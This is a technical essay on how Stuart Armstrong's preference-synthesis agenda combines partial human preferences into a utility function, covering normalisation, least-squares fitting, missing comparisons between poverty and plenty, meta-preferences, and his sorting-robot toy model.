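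A barely good world can surely rank below a mildly bad one. Some people, for example, would rather live in a poor but close-knit village than be well fed in permanent solitary confinement. Such cases might justify a small overlap between the classes, but the overlap that the three preferences produce doesn't come from this judgement. None of them counts social connection in a world of extreme poverty, so the function gives the village the same utility as any other poor place with the same safety net.

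The overlap also produces a result that is hard to defend on any view. A world of extreme poverty with a good safety net and no social connection has a utility of 3 − *w* on the scale of the chain formula. If the poverty ends and everything else stays the same, including the safety net, the preference about safety nets no longer applies, the preference about social connection begins to apply, and the utility becomes *w* − 3. If *w* is below 3, the AI counts the end of poverty as a loss, even though nothing in the world has become worse. So the person needs a weight of at least 3 here even if they believe only that poverty is worse when other things are equal, and not that all plenty beats all poverty.

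To get both the village and this case right, the person would need a fourth preference that compares particular poor worlds with particular rich ones. Changing *w* can't do this because it moves whole classes at a time.

Engineers who train language models on several rewards can prioritize one goal in a different way, by giving the reward for an easier goal only when the reward for the more important goal has reached a set threshold. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *GDPO*. They report that raising a reward's weight doesn't always work, because if one goal is much easier than the other, a model often optimizes for the easy one whatever the weights. In their experiments, models trained with a threshold did better on the important goal than models trained with a larger weight alone.

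The failure they describe comes from how models learn, whereas in Armstrong's sum a term with a large enough weight always outweighs the rest. Their remedy would still achieve full separation, and nobody would need to find the right *w*. An AI would get credit for meeting everyone's needs, and only then could it get more for social connection or safety nets. But the preference about safety nets applies only in poverty, so the AI would never get credit for satisfying it. If the AI couldn't end the poverty, it would have no reason to make life in poverty better. The remedy therefore removes people's preferences about bad situations, which were the basis of the objection.

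### Extreme situations

The research agenda makes the repair harder in the worst cases because it gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell. Its reason is that people know little about such situations, and their concepts may not apply there. Extreme poverty may or may not count as extreme in this sense. Hundreds of millions of people live in it, but the person whose preferences the AI is collecting may never have seen it.

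*Models of preferences in distant situations* shows why such a person's opinions might deserve less weight. Armstrong imagines someone who says that if they were poor, they would save rather than consume, and would ask their personal accountant for the best plan for poor people. If they actually became poor, they would consume rather than save. The assumption that they would still have an accountant can be dismissed as a factual mistake, but Armstrong finds it hard to say whether the present opinion or the later one is the person's real preference.

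This is a good reason to discount what a rich person thinks about life within poverty, but a much weaker reason to discount their opinion that poverty is worse than plenty, which poor people are likely to share. Whether the discount helps or hurts the repair depends on which preferences it covers. On the mean-max scale with eight worlds, if the rule halves the weight of every preference that mentions poverty, full separation requires *w* to be above 1.5 before the discount, because the preference about social connection concerns ordinary life and keeps its full weight. If the rule cuts those weights to a tenth, *w* has to be above 5.5. But if it halves only the preference about safety nets and leaves the class ranking alone, *w* only has to be above 0.75.

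The agenda gives less weight to preferences about unfamiliar situations, so for a world like hell it gives less weight to the judgement that matters most. The agenda concedes in a footnote that a person may be extremely certain of such a preference, and that the lower weight is then an assumption of the process.

The agenda partly makes up for this by giving ambiguous extreme situations a slight negative value. Armstrong also said in the interview that exotic worlds seem likelier to be very bad than very good. But his penalty is for moral ambiguity, and he says that distance from today's world isn't enough to incur it, so a future with spaceships and today's morality gets no penalty. By the same reasoning, a world in which everyone is tortured gets no penalty either, because nobody doubts that it is bad. Its low value must come from the person's own preferences, which the agenda has weakened.

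A commenter on *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* argued for erring on the side of a strong class ranking. An AI that is good at its job brings about whichever world it rates highest, so it may well create a world it rates much too highly, whereas it only misses an opportunity if it rates a world too low. By this argument, overvaluing poverty is a worse mistake than undervaluing it. The argument is sound if the AI can avoid a world without giving up much. But an AI in a country that is already poor can't simply avoid poverty, and an AI with *w* = 200 may give up a great deal to avoid a small risk of it.

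### Very general preferences as a safeguard

The agenda's main protection against disasters of this kind is that a person also has very general preferences, which apply to all worlds. Armstrong imagines a synthesis that combines someone's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth, extrapolates badly, and arrives at something like "kill everyone". A strong general preference against killing everyone would push the result away from that.

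Adding a ninth world, in which everyone is dead, to the eight shows that this protection is necessary. None of the three preferences mentions this world, so its utility is 0. Without the class ranking, it ranks above two of the four poverty worlds. Setting *w* = 4, on the scale of the chain formula, finally puts plenty above poverty, but it also puts all four poverty worlds below 0. The AI would then rather kill everyone than leave them in poverty with a good safety net.

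"Don't kill everyone" fixes this if it is strong enough. It is itself a class ranking, with all the living worlds in one class and the dead world in the other. Each unit of its weight adds 2 to the gap between the classes. The worst poverty world has a utility of −7, so the new preference needs a weight above 3.5 to rank death below it. With mean-max, the share of worlds in each class matters again. If one world in nine is dead, a weight of 1 lowers death by 9 relative to everything else, which is more than enough. If nine in ten are dead, the same weight lowers death by only about 1.1. In that case, an AI with *w* = 1.5 would still prefer death to three of the four poverty worlds.

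The new preference does not fix the original problem, because it raises all eight living worlds by the same amount. A general preference protects against a disaster only if it ranks that disaster below the alternatives. A preference against hunger would help here, since it applies to rich and poor worlds alike, and it would have much the same effect as Armstrong's third preference.

Human extinction is also about as extreme and unfamiliar as a situation can be. If the agenda's discount applies to it, the preference "don't kill everyone" loses weight, as do people's opinions about heaven and hell. Armstrong would have to exempt such preferences from the discount or rely on them being strong enough to prevail even after it is applied.

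## Does fitting all the preferences together avoid the fault?

In September 2019 Armstrong stopped building a utility function from each preference and adding the results. His new method fits a single function to all of a person's comparisons at once. It handles contradictory preferences better than adding does, but the two statements about poverty and social connection don't contradict each other, and for them both methods give the same answer.

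### Ninety-four smiles

Adding preferences together can work even when they contradict each other. In a follow-up to the July post, Armstrong imagined a population of a hundred people and someone with two preferences about how many of them smile. The first is that more smiling is always better. The second is that each smile from the 95th onwards makes the world worse, because it gets creepy when almost everyone smiles all the time. The two preferences therefore rank worlds with more than 94 smiles in opposite orders.

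Let *n* be the number of people smiling. After mean-max normalisation, the first preference gives a utility of *n*/50 − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The second gives a utility of 0 for up to 94 smiles, and each further smile lowers it by 101/21, or about 4.81. The fall is steep because the second preference lowers utility in only six of the 101 worlds, so its average utility is close to its maximum, and the normalisation divides by the small difference between them.

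With equal weights, the total rises slowly to a peak at 94 smiles and then drops sharply. If the first preference has weight 1, the second keeps the peak at 94 as long as its weight *w*₂ makes the loss from one more smile larger than the gain:

*w*₂ × 101/21 > 1/50, or *w*₂ > 21/5050.

That is a weight of about 0.004. Below it, the best world is the one in which all hundred people smile.

A peak at 94 is a sensible compromise, but the function ranks other worlds strangely. With equal weights, a world with 95 smiles scores about −3.9 and a world with none scores −1, so an AI that could choose only between these two would stop everyone from smiling.

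The result also depends on whether the narrow preference is for something or against it. Suppose smiles are bad, except that near-universal smiling is good. The preference for near-universal smiling then needs a weight above 585/303, or about 1.93, to change which world is best, more than 460 times the earlier threshold. Armstrong defends this asymmetry, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord object to. He argues that a preference against a few worlds leaves plenty of room for other preferences, while a preference for a few worlds rules out nearly everything else. He also says that the proper way to settle such a conflict is to ask why the person values smiles and why universal smiling seems creepy, and that his example deliberately leaves this out.

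Whatever the weights, this example has no missing offset, because the preference for more smiles already ranks all 101 worlds in one chain.

### From adding to fitting

*Toy model piece #5* gives the example that made Armstrong give up the adding method. A person has five preferences, each with weight 1: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D, and B over E. Under the adding method, each preference adds 1/2 to the better world's score and subtracts 1/2 from the worse one's. A is better in two comparisons, so it scores 1. B is better in three and worse in one, so it also scores 1. They tie, although the person prefers A to B. If the person also preferred B to some sixth world, B would score higher than A.

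Adding counts how often a world wins, regardless of which worlds it beats. *A graph interpretation of the least squares ranking method* (Csató, 2015) gives a similar example with seven options, where two tie under adding even though one beat an option that beat the other.

Armstrong also thought that adding made the gap between A and C too large. The preferences for A over B and B over C already imply that A is better than C, and together they produce a gap of 1. Stating A over C as well doubles the gap.

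In the new method, each comparison sets a target. If a preference with weight *w* ranks world H above world G, then U(H) − U(G) should equal *w*. Often no function can meet every target, so Armstrong chooses the one with the smallest total of squared misses:

sum of (*w* − (U(H) − U(G)))².

When one preference compares many pairs, Armstrong averages the squared errors over those pairs and multiplies the average by the preference's weight. The weight sets both how large the utility gap in each pair should be and how much it matters to get that gap right. He thinks the two are usually correlated in people.

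We can set B to 0. D and E each appear in only one comparison, so they can both be exactly 1 below B. The targets for A, B and C can't all be met, because if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, A is 2 above C instead of 1. In the best fit, A and C are equally far from B by symmetry, at *a* and −*a*. The squared misses add up to 2(1 − *a*)² + (1 − 2*a*)², which is smallest when *a* = 2/3.

| World | Adding | Fitting, with B at 0 |
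|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −2/3 |
| D | −1/2 | −1 |
| E | −1/2 | −1 |

A now ranks above B, and the gap between A and C is 4/3. This is between the gap of 1 from the direct comparison and the 2 implied by the other two comparisons.

A result in Csató and Bozóki (2026), *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, gives a more intuitive way to reach the same numbers. It involves leaving out each of the three comparisons among A, B and C in turn, working out every gap from the other two, and averaging the results. A is 1 above B when the comparison between A and C is left out, and also when the one between B and C is left out. A and B are level when the comparison between them is left out. The average gap between A and B is therefore 2/3.

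Statisticians call this least squares and have used it to rank football teams since at least the 1970s. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) shows that it gives the same ranking as adding if every pair of options has been compared equally often. So adding is a reasonable method for complete data, but it goes wrong on preferences like Armstrong's because a person compares some worlds many times and others hardly at all.

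Fitting has its own weakness. It can reverse a direct comparison even when nobody's preferences run in a circle. In an example from Csató and Bozóki, there are seven options and eleven comparisons of equal strength. Option 1 beats options 2, 6 and 7, and nothing beats option 1, yet it scores 34/49 and option 2 scores 36/49. The other comparisons push options 6 and 7 down to −42/49 and −39/49. Each comparison calls for a gap of only 1, so the fit lowers option 1 to reduce the excess gaps between it and those two options.

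Armstrong rejected adding because it tied two worlds that the person had ranked, and reversing their ranking is worse than a tie. A reversal takes at least seven options, so it can't happen in his example, but a real person's preferences would cover far more than seven worlds. Csató and Bozóki recommend instead filling in the missing comparisons so that the worst inconsistency among any three options is as small as possible, then the next worst, and so on. If the stated preferences contain no circles, the final ranking never contradicts a direct comparison.

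Fitting two sets of comparisons together can also reverse a ranking they share, putting B above A when each set alone puts A above B. Csató (2015), in *On the additivity of preference aggregation methods*, compares six ranking methods and finds that only adding up each world's results rules this out. But he thinks the guarantee isn't worth it, because it comes from ignoring how good a world's competitors were.

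### What the leftover error measures

In the triangle of A, B and C, the fit misses each target by 1/3, so the squared errors add up to 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. Changing only the third comparison shows where this error comes from.

| Third comparison, after A over B and B over C | Fitted A, B, C | Leftover error |
|---|---|---|
| A over C, with a gap of 2 | 1, 0, −1 | 0 |
| A over C, with a gap of 1 | 2/3, 0, −2/3 | 1/3 |
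| C over A, with a gap of 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

The error is calculated from a sum around the triangle, from A to B to C and back to A, in which each step down adds its gap and each step up subtracts it. The sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for the first row, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for the second, and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the third. Squaring this sum and dividing by 3 gives the error.

*Least Squares Ranking on Graphs* (Hirani, Kalyanaraman and Watts, 2010) compares three triangles of the same kinds and also finds a three-way tie in the last, which describes the stamp collector. An AI that used the fitted function for her would consider the three stamps equally good and wouldn't pay 10 cents for any of the swaps. This seems to serve her better than paying for a series of swaps that ends with the stamp she started with.

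In the middle row, the person ranks A above B, B above C, and A above C, so there is no circle of this kind, but the strengths of the preferences don't add up. Jiang and colleagues prove that any set of comparisons splits in exactly one way into a part that a utility function can reproduce and a cyclic part. Here the stated gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A are 1, 1 and −1. The utility function gives gaps of 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. This leaves 1/3 at each step, which is a weak preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

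"Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory" uses the size of the circular part to judge how reliable the ranking is, and also looks at where the circularity occurs. Gourmets' combined preferences might be circular among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and again among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even though nearly all gourmets prefer the second group to the first. The ranking of the two groups is then reliable even though the ranking within each isn't.

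Fitting a utility function to all the preferences discards the circular part. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that no reward model, which scores a language model's answers, can represent circular preferences. It also notes that three people with different rankings are enough to create a circle in a group's preferences. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a model that gives each answer a score and adds a separate term for circular preferences between pairs of answers. This model predicted human preferences better than models with only the scores or only the circular term.

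None of this helps with poverty and plenty, because the important comparison is missing there, whereas the gourmets' comparisons of food conflict. In the eight-world example, the comparisons within each class form a chain, so a utility function can meet all of them exactly. The leftover error is 0, and by this certificate the function is perfect, but the error can only reveal comparisons that disagree, not one that is missing.

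### When no comparison links two classes

Fitting all the preferences together still does not determine the offset between poverty and plenty. Least squares has a unique solution, up to a harmless constant added to every utility, only if comparisons link every world to every other, directly or through other worlds. If the worlds fall into separate linked sets, each set beyond the first adds another free constant, and these constants are the offsets that Holmes counted.

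Hirani and colleagues treat each linked set as a separate ranking problem. Csató finds it "strange" to put sets with no links between them on the same scale.

Armstrong had come close to the same view shortly before. When he redefined partial preferences in September, he fixed the gaps within each chain but left open the position of one chain relative to another, because he had found that any rule for it caused problems when he combined several preferences. But an AI that has to choose between poverty and plenty needs a number for both. So in *Toy model piece #5*, after the fit, he shifts every linked set so that they all have the same average. If the only preferences are A over C and B over D, then A and B each get 1/2, C and D each get −1/2, and E, which appears in no preference, gets 0.

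If A and C are needs-met worlds and B and D are poverty worlds, this is the commenter's objection again. The equal averages, which followed from the formula for a chain in the July version, are now an explicit choice.

A reader asked why the classes should have equal averages. The reply was that nothing yet distinguishes them, and that equal averages behave well if one later adds a utility function that does. The second reason fits poorly with the post, which has just abandoned adding utility functions. Under the new method, a comparison between a needs-met world and a poverty world would be one more target. It would link the two classes, so the rule about equal averages would no longer apply to them. The rule therefore matters only when the AI has no comparison between the classes, and in that case it should probably seek one. Armstrong kept the rule in *Full toy model for preference learning*,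 where he admitted that it produced "very odd values".

Others can end up with the same rule without choosing it. When several solutions fit equally well, Jiang and colleagues take the one whose utilities have the smallest sum of squares. If all the options are linked, this choice only fixes the harmless constant. If they aren't, it gives every linked set an average of 0, since moving a set's average away from 0 increases the sum of squares. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses this solution in one of its methods for ranking language models. A programmer who applied the same calculation to the eight worlds would get equal averages for poverty and plenty, with no warning that the data don't determine how the two compare.

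### How much one comparison does

A single comparison between the classes fixes the offset between them, but its effect depends heavily on which two worlds it compares. Armstrong's September version scales each chain so that its best world is 1 above its worst. If one comparison with weight *w* links a chain of needs-met worlds to a chain of poverty worlds, the fit can match it exactly, because nothing else constrains the offset.

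| Comparison added | Needs-met average minus poverty average | Every needs-met world ranks higher if |
|---|---|---|
| Best needs-met over worst poverty | *w* − 1 | *w* is above 2 |
| Best needs-met over best poverty | *w* | *w* is above 1 |
| Worst needs-met over worst poverty | *w* | *w* is above 1 |
| Worst needs-met over best poverty | *w* + 1 | *w* is above 0 |

The last comparison separates the classes, however small its weight. If the worst needs-met world is even slightly better than the best poverty world, every needs-met world must be better than every poverty world.

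The comparison in the top row is the easiest to agree with, but it can do harm. With *w* = 1/2, it puts the best needs-met world only 1/2 above the worst poverty world. The needs-met worlds then average 1/2 less than the poverty worlds, so the AI was better off with the arbitrary rule. Someone who meant the weight literally would choose a much larger one, since the gap covers everything that separates the best of plenty from the worst of poverty. If the true offset is 3, the right weights for the four rows are 4, 3, 3 and 2, and each gives the same function. The harm comes from rough weights, such as a default of 1 for every preference. Such a mistake can't be detected from a single link, because the leftover error is 0 whatever the link's weight, but a second link would provide a check.

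Someone might instead prefer the best poverty world to the worst needs-met world, with a weight of 0.3. The two classes then overlap by 0.3, but needs-met worlds are still better on average by 0.7.

The class-ranking preference that Armstrong offered the commenter is a larger set of links, with sixteen targets of *w*. Armstrong didn't run this case, but when the two chains have weight 1, his formula puts the averages of the classes exactly *w* apart and shrinks the gaps within each class to 8/(8 + 3*w*) of their former size. The gaps shrink because the sixteen targets are all equal, so any difference between two needs-met worlds counts as a miss.

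With *w* = 1, each chain now spans 8/11, and the worst needs-met world is 3/11 above the best poverty world. Those two worlds were tied when the normalised functions were added with equal weights. Ranking every needs-met world above every poverty world requires *w* above about 0.77, compared with 1 before. Listing three more grades of destitution leaves this threshold at about 0.77, whereas under mean-max it raised the threshold to 1.27. Refusing to accept a 1% risk of mass poverty in exchange for much more social connection requires a weight of about 12, compared with 67 when adding on the same scale.

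Fitting therefore makes the repair work better and makes the number of listed worlds matter less. But part of the improvement comes from shrinking the preferences about social connection and safety nets, even though a person who says that poverty is terrible hasn't said that social connection matters less. At a weight of 12, the gaps for these preferences are less than a fifth of their original size.

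Armstrong's September definition of a partial preference would avoid this shrinking. It matches each world with one counterpart that differs in a single respect, such as having one person fewer, and ranks one of the two above the other. This can express that plenty is better than poverty when other things are equal, but not that every needs-met world is better than every poverty world. Matching the eight worlds by their rank within each class reduces the class ranking's targets from sixteen to four. All four agree with the chains, so the gaps within each class keep their size, and full separation again requires *w* above 1.

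## Is the ranking of classes a meta-preference, and what do meta-preferences add?

Armstrong offered the commenter the preference that extreme poverty is worse than having all needs met. By the definitions in his research agenda, this is an ordinary preference about worlds, although it resembles a meta-preference because it determines how two other preferences relate to each other. The distinction matters because most of the agenda's meta-preferences can't change the offset between plenty and poverty.

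### How the agenda uses meta-preferences

In the agenda, a person endorses or rejects lower-level preferences through standard meta-preferences, such as "I want to be more generous" or "I want my preferences to be consistent". Armstrong first combines a person's meta-preferences, much as he combines ordinary preferences, and then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the lower-level preferences.

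A higher-level preference doesn't automatically override a lower-level one. For example, someone may vaguely want to follow a formal standard of behaviour and also love a particular person very much. Under the agenda, the love can prevail because it is stronger.

Other meta-preferences are about how to combine preferences. Armstrong accepts "simple preferences should get extra weight", which changes how the synthesis works, but not "the finished utility function should be simple", because it prescribes the result.

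"Extreme poverty is worse than having all needs met" ranks worlds, not preferences, and in *Toy model piece #1* Armstrong called it a third preference. A meta-preference would be about other preferences, for example "my preferences within bad situations should never count in favour of bad situations".

### What each can do to the offset

The ordinary preference moves the offset directly, by an amount that depends on its weight.

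The meta-preference can't rank every needs-met world above every poverty world just by changing weights, because each chain averages 0 whatever its weight. Even if it removes the preference about safety nets altogether, all four poverty worlds get 0 and still rank above the two needs-met worlds with the least social connection. The AI would also have no preference about whether poor people have a safety net.

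A meta-preference about the method can do more, because it can change where a chain's zero is. The person could ask for a preference that applies only in bad situations to assign 0 to the best of them and negative values to the rest. They could also ask for one that applies only in good situations to assign 0 to the worst of them and positive values to the rest.

| World | Default | Best poverty world at 0 | Worst needs-met world also at 0 |
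|---|---|---|---|
| Needs met, much social connection | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Needs met, some social connection | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Needs met, little social connection | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Needs met, no social connection | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Extreme poverty, good safety net | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Extreme poverty, fair safety net | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Extreme poverty, weak safety net | −1 | −4 | −4 |
| Extreme poverty, no safety net | −3 | −6 | −6 |

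The numbers in the middle column satisfy the meta-preference as stated, since the preference about safety nets never adds to a poverty world's score. But poverty with a good safety net still ranks above two needs-met worlds, because the preference about social connection lowers their scores. With both rules, the best poverty world and the worst needs-met world tie, and the numbers are the same as those the class-ranking preference produces with a weight of 3.

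The two rules improve on that preference in that nobody has to choose a weight, and adding worse grades of destitution no longer raises the value of ordinary poverty. But they don't reflect how much worse poverty is than plenty. If there was a good safety net, the AI would still accept up to a two-thirds risk of mass poverty to turn little social connection into much. To change that, the person has to say how bad poverty is compared with plenty, which is again an ordinary preference.

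The most direct meta-preference would be "the finished utility function must rank every needs-met world above every poverty world". The agenda excludes it from the synthesis because it dictates the result, but Armstrong allows the designers to write down a few such criteria and check the finished function against them. This check would catch the fault, but someone would still have to decide how to repair it.

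Meta-preferences are better suited to contradictions. In *Toy model piece 2*, Armstrong says that appealing to meta-preferences is one proper way to resolve the earlier conflict about smiling. If the person disowns one of the two preferences, the other prevails. Preferences about poverty and plenty don't conflict in this way, so lowering a weight doesn't resolve anything.

### Frankfurt, Jeffrey and Sen

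Philosophers wrote about preferences over preferences long before Armstrong. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) is about which of a person's desires moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have another desire. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition when someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work.

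The handout also describes Frankfurt's two addicts. Each wants to take a drug and also wants not to. The unwilling addict wants to act on the second desire, while the other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which one he acts on. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt thinks neither has free will, because the unwilling addict doesn't have the will she wants and the wanton has no second-order volition for his will to match.

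An addict's two desires compete over a single act, whereas the preferences about social connection and safety nets never compete. Frankfurt's idea still fits the poverty example in one way, because a person can want her preference for safety nets to guide her choices between poor countries but not a choice between poverty and plenty. No single weight can express this, since the preference would need full weight within one class and no weight between classes.

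Richard Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (1974) is closer to decision theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers hold that what people rank are propositions. "She smokes" is a proposition, and so is "she prefers smoking to not smoking". Jeffrey lets a person rank both kinds, so a smoker can prefer smoking and also prefer to have the opposite preference.

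A serious objection to this model is that if she prefers smoking, all things considered, then a preference for not smoking would lead her to do what she likes less. By her own ranking, she should want to keep the preference she has. The objection has less force against Armstrong, whose partial preferences are not all-things-considered judgements. Someone can like smoking in one mental model and dislike being a smoker in another before the synthesis resolves the conflict.

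Jeffrey's model also blurs the line between preferences and meta-preferences. If worlds include what goes on in people's heads, then a preference about one's own preferences also ranks worlds. An AI could satisfy it by changing the person and leaving the weights alone. Charlie Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, a short talk, gives three things that "a smoker wants to quit" might mean:

- The smoker would take a pill that stopped them from smoking.
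- They have certain emotions, and talk in certain ways, that go with wanting to quit.
- They would try to change the code of a superhuman AI in training so that it didn't count smoking among their real preferences.

Steiner thinks these meanings form a pattern but have no common essence. Armstrong's standard meta-preferences match the third meaning, since they specify how much a preference should count. The economics paper *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* adds a fourth meaning by defining "preferring a preference" as preferring to behave as if one held it.

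In the poverty example, these meanings lead to quite different actions. Someone who says that their views on safety nets shouldn't make poverty look good is asking for a change in the AI's calculation, not for a pill that would stop them from caring about safety nets.

The economist Amartya Sen objected to using a single ranking. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says economists expect one ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done and describe their actual choices. Sen thought that a person with no use for distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool". People sometimes act out of commitment, which he distinguishes from sympathy. To account for this, *Rational Fools* (1977) replaces the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings.

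The commenter's two statements illustrate Sen's point. The statement about social connection is a judgement about society. The statement about safety nets concerns personal interest, since the original wording is about where "I" would prefer to live. Armstrong's method turns both into chains of the same kind. The agenda doesn't separate moral preferences from others unless the person does.

A metaranking could also favour one way of merging the two classes. There are 70 ways to merge the two chains of four worlds into one strict ranking without changing the order within either chain. Only one of these puts every needs-met world above every poverty world, and the person could rank it first. But a ranking of rankings only selects an order, and the AI needs the size of the offset to decide whether a risk of poverty is worth taking. The person would have to rank utility functions instead, and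 they couldn't do that sensibly without knowing how bad they think poverty is.

### The sorting robot

Armstrong tried out meta-preferences in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A robot sorts bleggs (blue eggs) and rubes (red cubes). The objects arrive on a conveyor belt that moves one square to the right at each of a thousand time steps and carries them out of the room if nobody picks them up. The robot can carry one object at a time and put it in a bin, on the floor or back on the belt.

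Armstrong imagines that sloppy training has left the robot with many separate preferences. The robot answers the same question a little differently each time, so the weight of each preference has an average and a spread. The average weights are as follows.

| Preference | Rubes | Bleggs |
|---|---|---|
| The right bin is better than the wrong bin | 20 | 17 |
| The right bin is better than the floor | 12 | 9 |
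| The floor is better than the wrong bin | 12 | 9 |
| The floor is better than the belt | 2 | none |
| Each step to the right on the belt is bad | 1 | 1 |

The robot cares less about bleggs than rubes, so Armstrong subtracts 3 from the weight of each rube preference to get the blegg version. The weight for the floor and the belt would then be −1, but he doesn't allow negative weights, so the robot has no preference between a blegg on the floor and one on the belt. The robot also has preferences among floor squares with a weight of only 0.001, which Armstrong expects machine learning to discard as noise.

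He then fits a utility function with the least-squares method from *Toy model piece #5*. Give a rube in the right bin a utility of *a*, one on the floor 0, and one in the wrong bin −*a*. The gap between the bins is 2*a* and should be 20, while the two gaps to the floor are *a* and should be 12. With each squared miss multiplied by its preference's weight, the total is

20(20 − 2*a*)² + 24(12 − *a*)².

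This is smallest at *a* = 1088/104, or about 10.46, a compromise between the 10 implied by the first preference and the 12 implied by the other two. The same calculation for bleggs gives 740/86, or about 8.60.

The equal-average rule causes trouble on the belt, because the robot's preferences link the four belt squares to one another and to the outcome where the blegg leaves the room, but not to the floor or the bins. The rule makes both groups average 0, so a blegg on the belt gets 2, 1, 0 or −1, from left to right, and −2 once it has left the room. A blegg on the floor gets 0. Armstrong points out that common-sense values would start at 0 on the left of the belt and fall to −4 once the blegg has left the room.

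These odd values seldom affect the robot's choices, because it can lift an object off the belt before the end. Usually only the penalties for losing an object matter (4.44 for a rube and 2 for a blegg). But a robot that reached the last time step beside the left end of the belt, with a blegg in hand, would score 2 for putting it on the belt and 0 for putting it on the floor, even though its only preference about the belt is that moving along it is bad.

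For bleggs, then, the belt is in the same position as poverty in the commenter's example.

### Only the bins matter

Armstrong gives the robot two meta-preferences. One, with weight 1, is to treat rubes and bleggs symmetrically. The other, with weight 2, is that only preferences involving the bins should matter.

The symmetry meta-preference moves each rube weight and its matching blegg weight towards each other by 1. The rube weights for the bins go from 20, 12 and 12 to 19, 11 and 11, and the blegg weights from 17, 9 and 9 to 18, 10 and 10. If the meta-preference had a weight of 1.5, the matching weights would be equal. Fitting the new weights gives a utility of about 9.84 for a rube in the right bin and 9.22 for a blegg.

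The meta-preference about bins subtracts 2 from the weight of each belt preference. These weights are 2 and 1, so both preferences disappear, along with the odd values. If the preference for the floor over the belt had started with a weight of 5, its weight would have fallen to 3.

The robot drops its preferences about the belt instead of working out how the belt compares with the floor. A blegg that leaves the room now gets the same utility as one on the floor. The same is true of rubes, even though the robot had a sensible preference for keeping them on the floor.

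In Armstrong's example, deleting the robot's belt preferences also removes a reason for caution. Strange objects start to arrive, some alive and some floating in the air, and the robot can press a button to stop them. If it has only its bin preferences, pressing the button is worth nothing, because it can ignore the objects. If it still has its belt preferences and is cautious, it might press the button, since losing an object that partly counts as a rube or a blegg could carry a penalty. With the original weights, an object that is half rube and half blegg would make the button worth up to 4.44/2 + 2/2 = 3.22.

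Deletion works fairly well for the robot because most of what it cares about happens at the bins, but it works much worse for poverty. The meta-preference "only my preferences about needs-met worlds should matter" would leave every poverty world at 0, above two of the needs-met worlds. It would also discard the person's only preference about how to improve life in poverty.

### Could symmetry have supplied the missing comparison?

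The symmetry meta-preference could have repaired the belt values better, though Armstrong doesn't mention this. The preference for the floor over the belt has a weight of 2 for rubes and 0 for bleggs. Moving each weight by 1 towards the other would make both 1, so the robot could then compare a blegg on the floor with a blegg on the belt. This doesn't happen in Armstrong's example because the meta-preference about bins removes both comparisons.

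With the symmetry meta-preference alone, the fit would put the four belt squares an average of 1 below the floor, whereas the equal-average rule puts them 0.5 above it. The leftmost square could still be up to 0.5 above the floor, because a weight of 1 corresponds to only a small gap. The repair also depends on giving the missing preference a weight of 0. If Armstrong had kept the −1 from his subtraction, adding 1 would only have brought it to 0, and the comparison would still be missing.

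A meta-preference can therefore supply a missing comparison by copying one from somewhere else. For example, someone may strongly believe that poverty would be worse than plenty for their own family, but never have compared the two for strangers. If they also want to treat strangers as they treat their family, the synthesis can apply the same comparison to strangers. Under Armstrong's rule, the comparison for the family becomes weaker as the one for strangers becomes stronger, just as the robot's preference about rubes falls from 2 to 1. This works only if the person has already compared the classes somewhere.

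Meta-preferences can also decide which answer counts when a person would answer differently at different times. In Armstrong's example, a second robot is added to the room. Asked in advance, the first robot values both robots' sorting equally, but asked partway through, it mainly wants to catch up. At that point it maximises roughly the smaller of 2*U* and *U* + *V*, where *U* is the utility from its own sorting and *V* the utility from the other robot's. With *U* at 4 and *V* at 10, another unit of its own sorting adds 2 and another unit of the other robot's adds nothing. Once it has caught up, each adds 1.

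The robot might not foresee its change of mind. If it has a strong meta-preference for relying on its expected future judgements, the synthesis uses the answer the robot will give later, even though the robot now expects to give a different one. A rich person with a similar meta-preference would let the views they would hold in poverty replace their current ones. This would probably improve what the AI knows about life within poverty, but it would produce a comparison between poverty and plenty only if someone asked the poorer self for one.

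### Preferences that refer to themselves

Armstrong uses levels to stop preferences from changing their own weights. The agenda's example is "I want a simple moral system", which is itself a simple preference. If simple preferences get extra weight, so does this one, which then increases the weight of simple preferences further. "I want complexity in my values" is also a simple preference, so giving complex preferences more weight reduces its own relative weight.

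If a meta-preference starts with a weight of 1 and adds its own weight to every simple preference, including itself, its final weight *x* must satisfy *x* = 1 + *x*, which is impossible. If the AI kept repeating the adjustment, the weight would grow forever. If the meta-preference subtracts its weight instead, the equation becomes *x* = 1 − *x*, which has the solution *x* = 1/2. Armstrong's rule that a meta-preference may refer only to lower levels excludes both cases, even though the second has a consistent weight.

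The meta-preference about bad situations passes this test if it covers only ordinary preferences. Even if someone living in poverty held it, so that it arose in a bad situation, it wouldn't apply to itself.

The levels have to end somewhere, and Armstrong combines the meta-preferences on the highest level by his standard method, even if they reject it. The regress therefore ends with a choice by the designer. In the robot example, the standard method has a default weight. Armstrong considers a further meta-preference that would lower each preference's weight by its spread, which would change the utilities of correct sorting to 9 and 8.40. How far the result moves towards these numbers depends on the weight of this meta-preference relative to the default weight.

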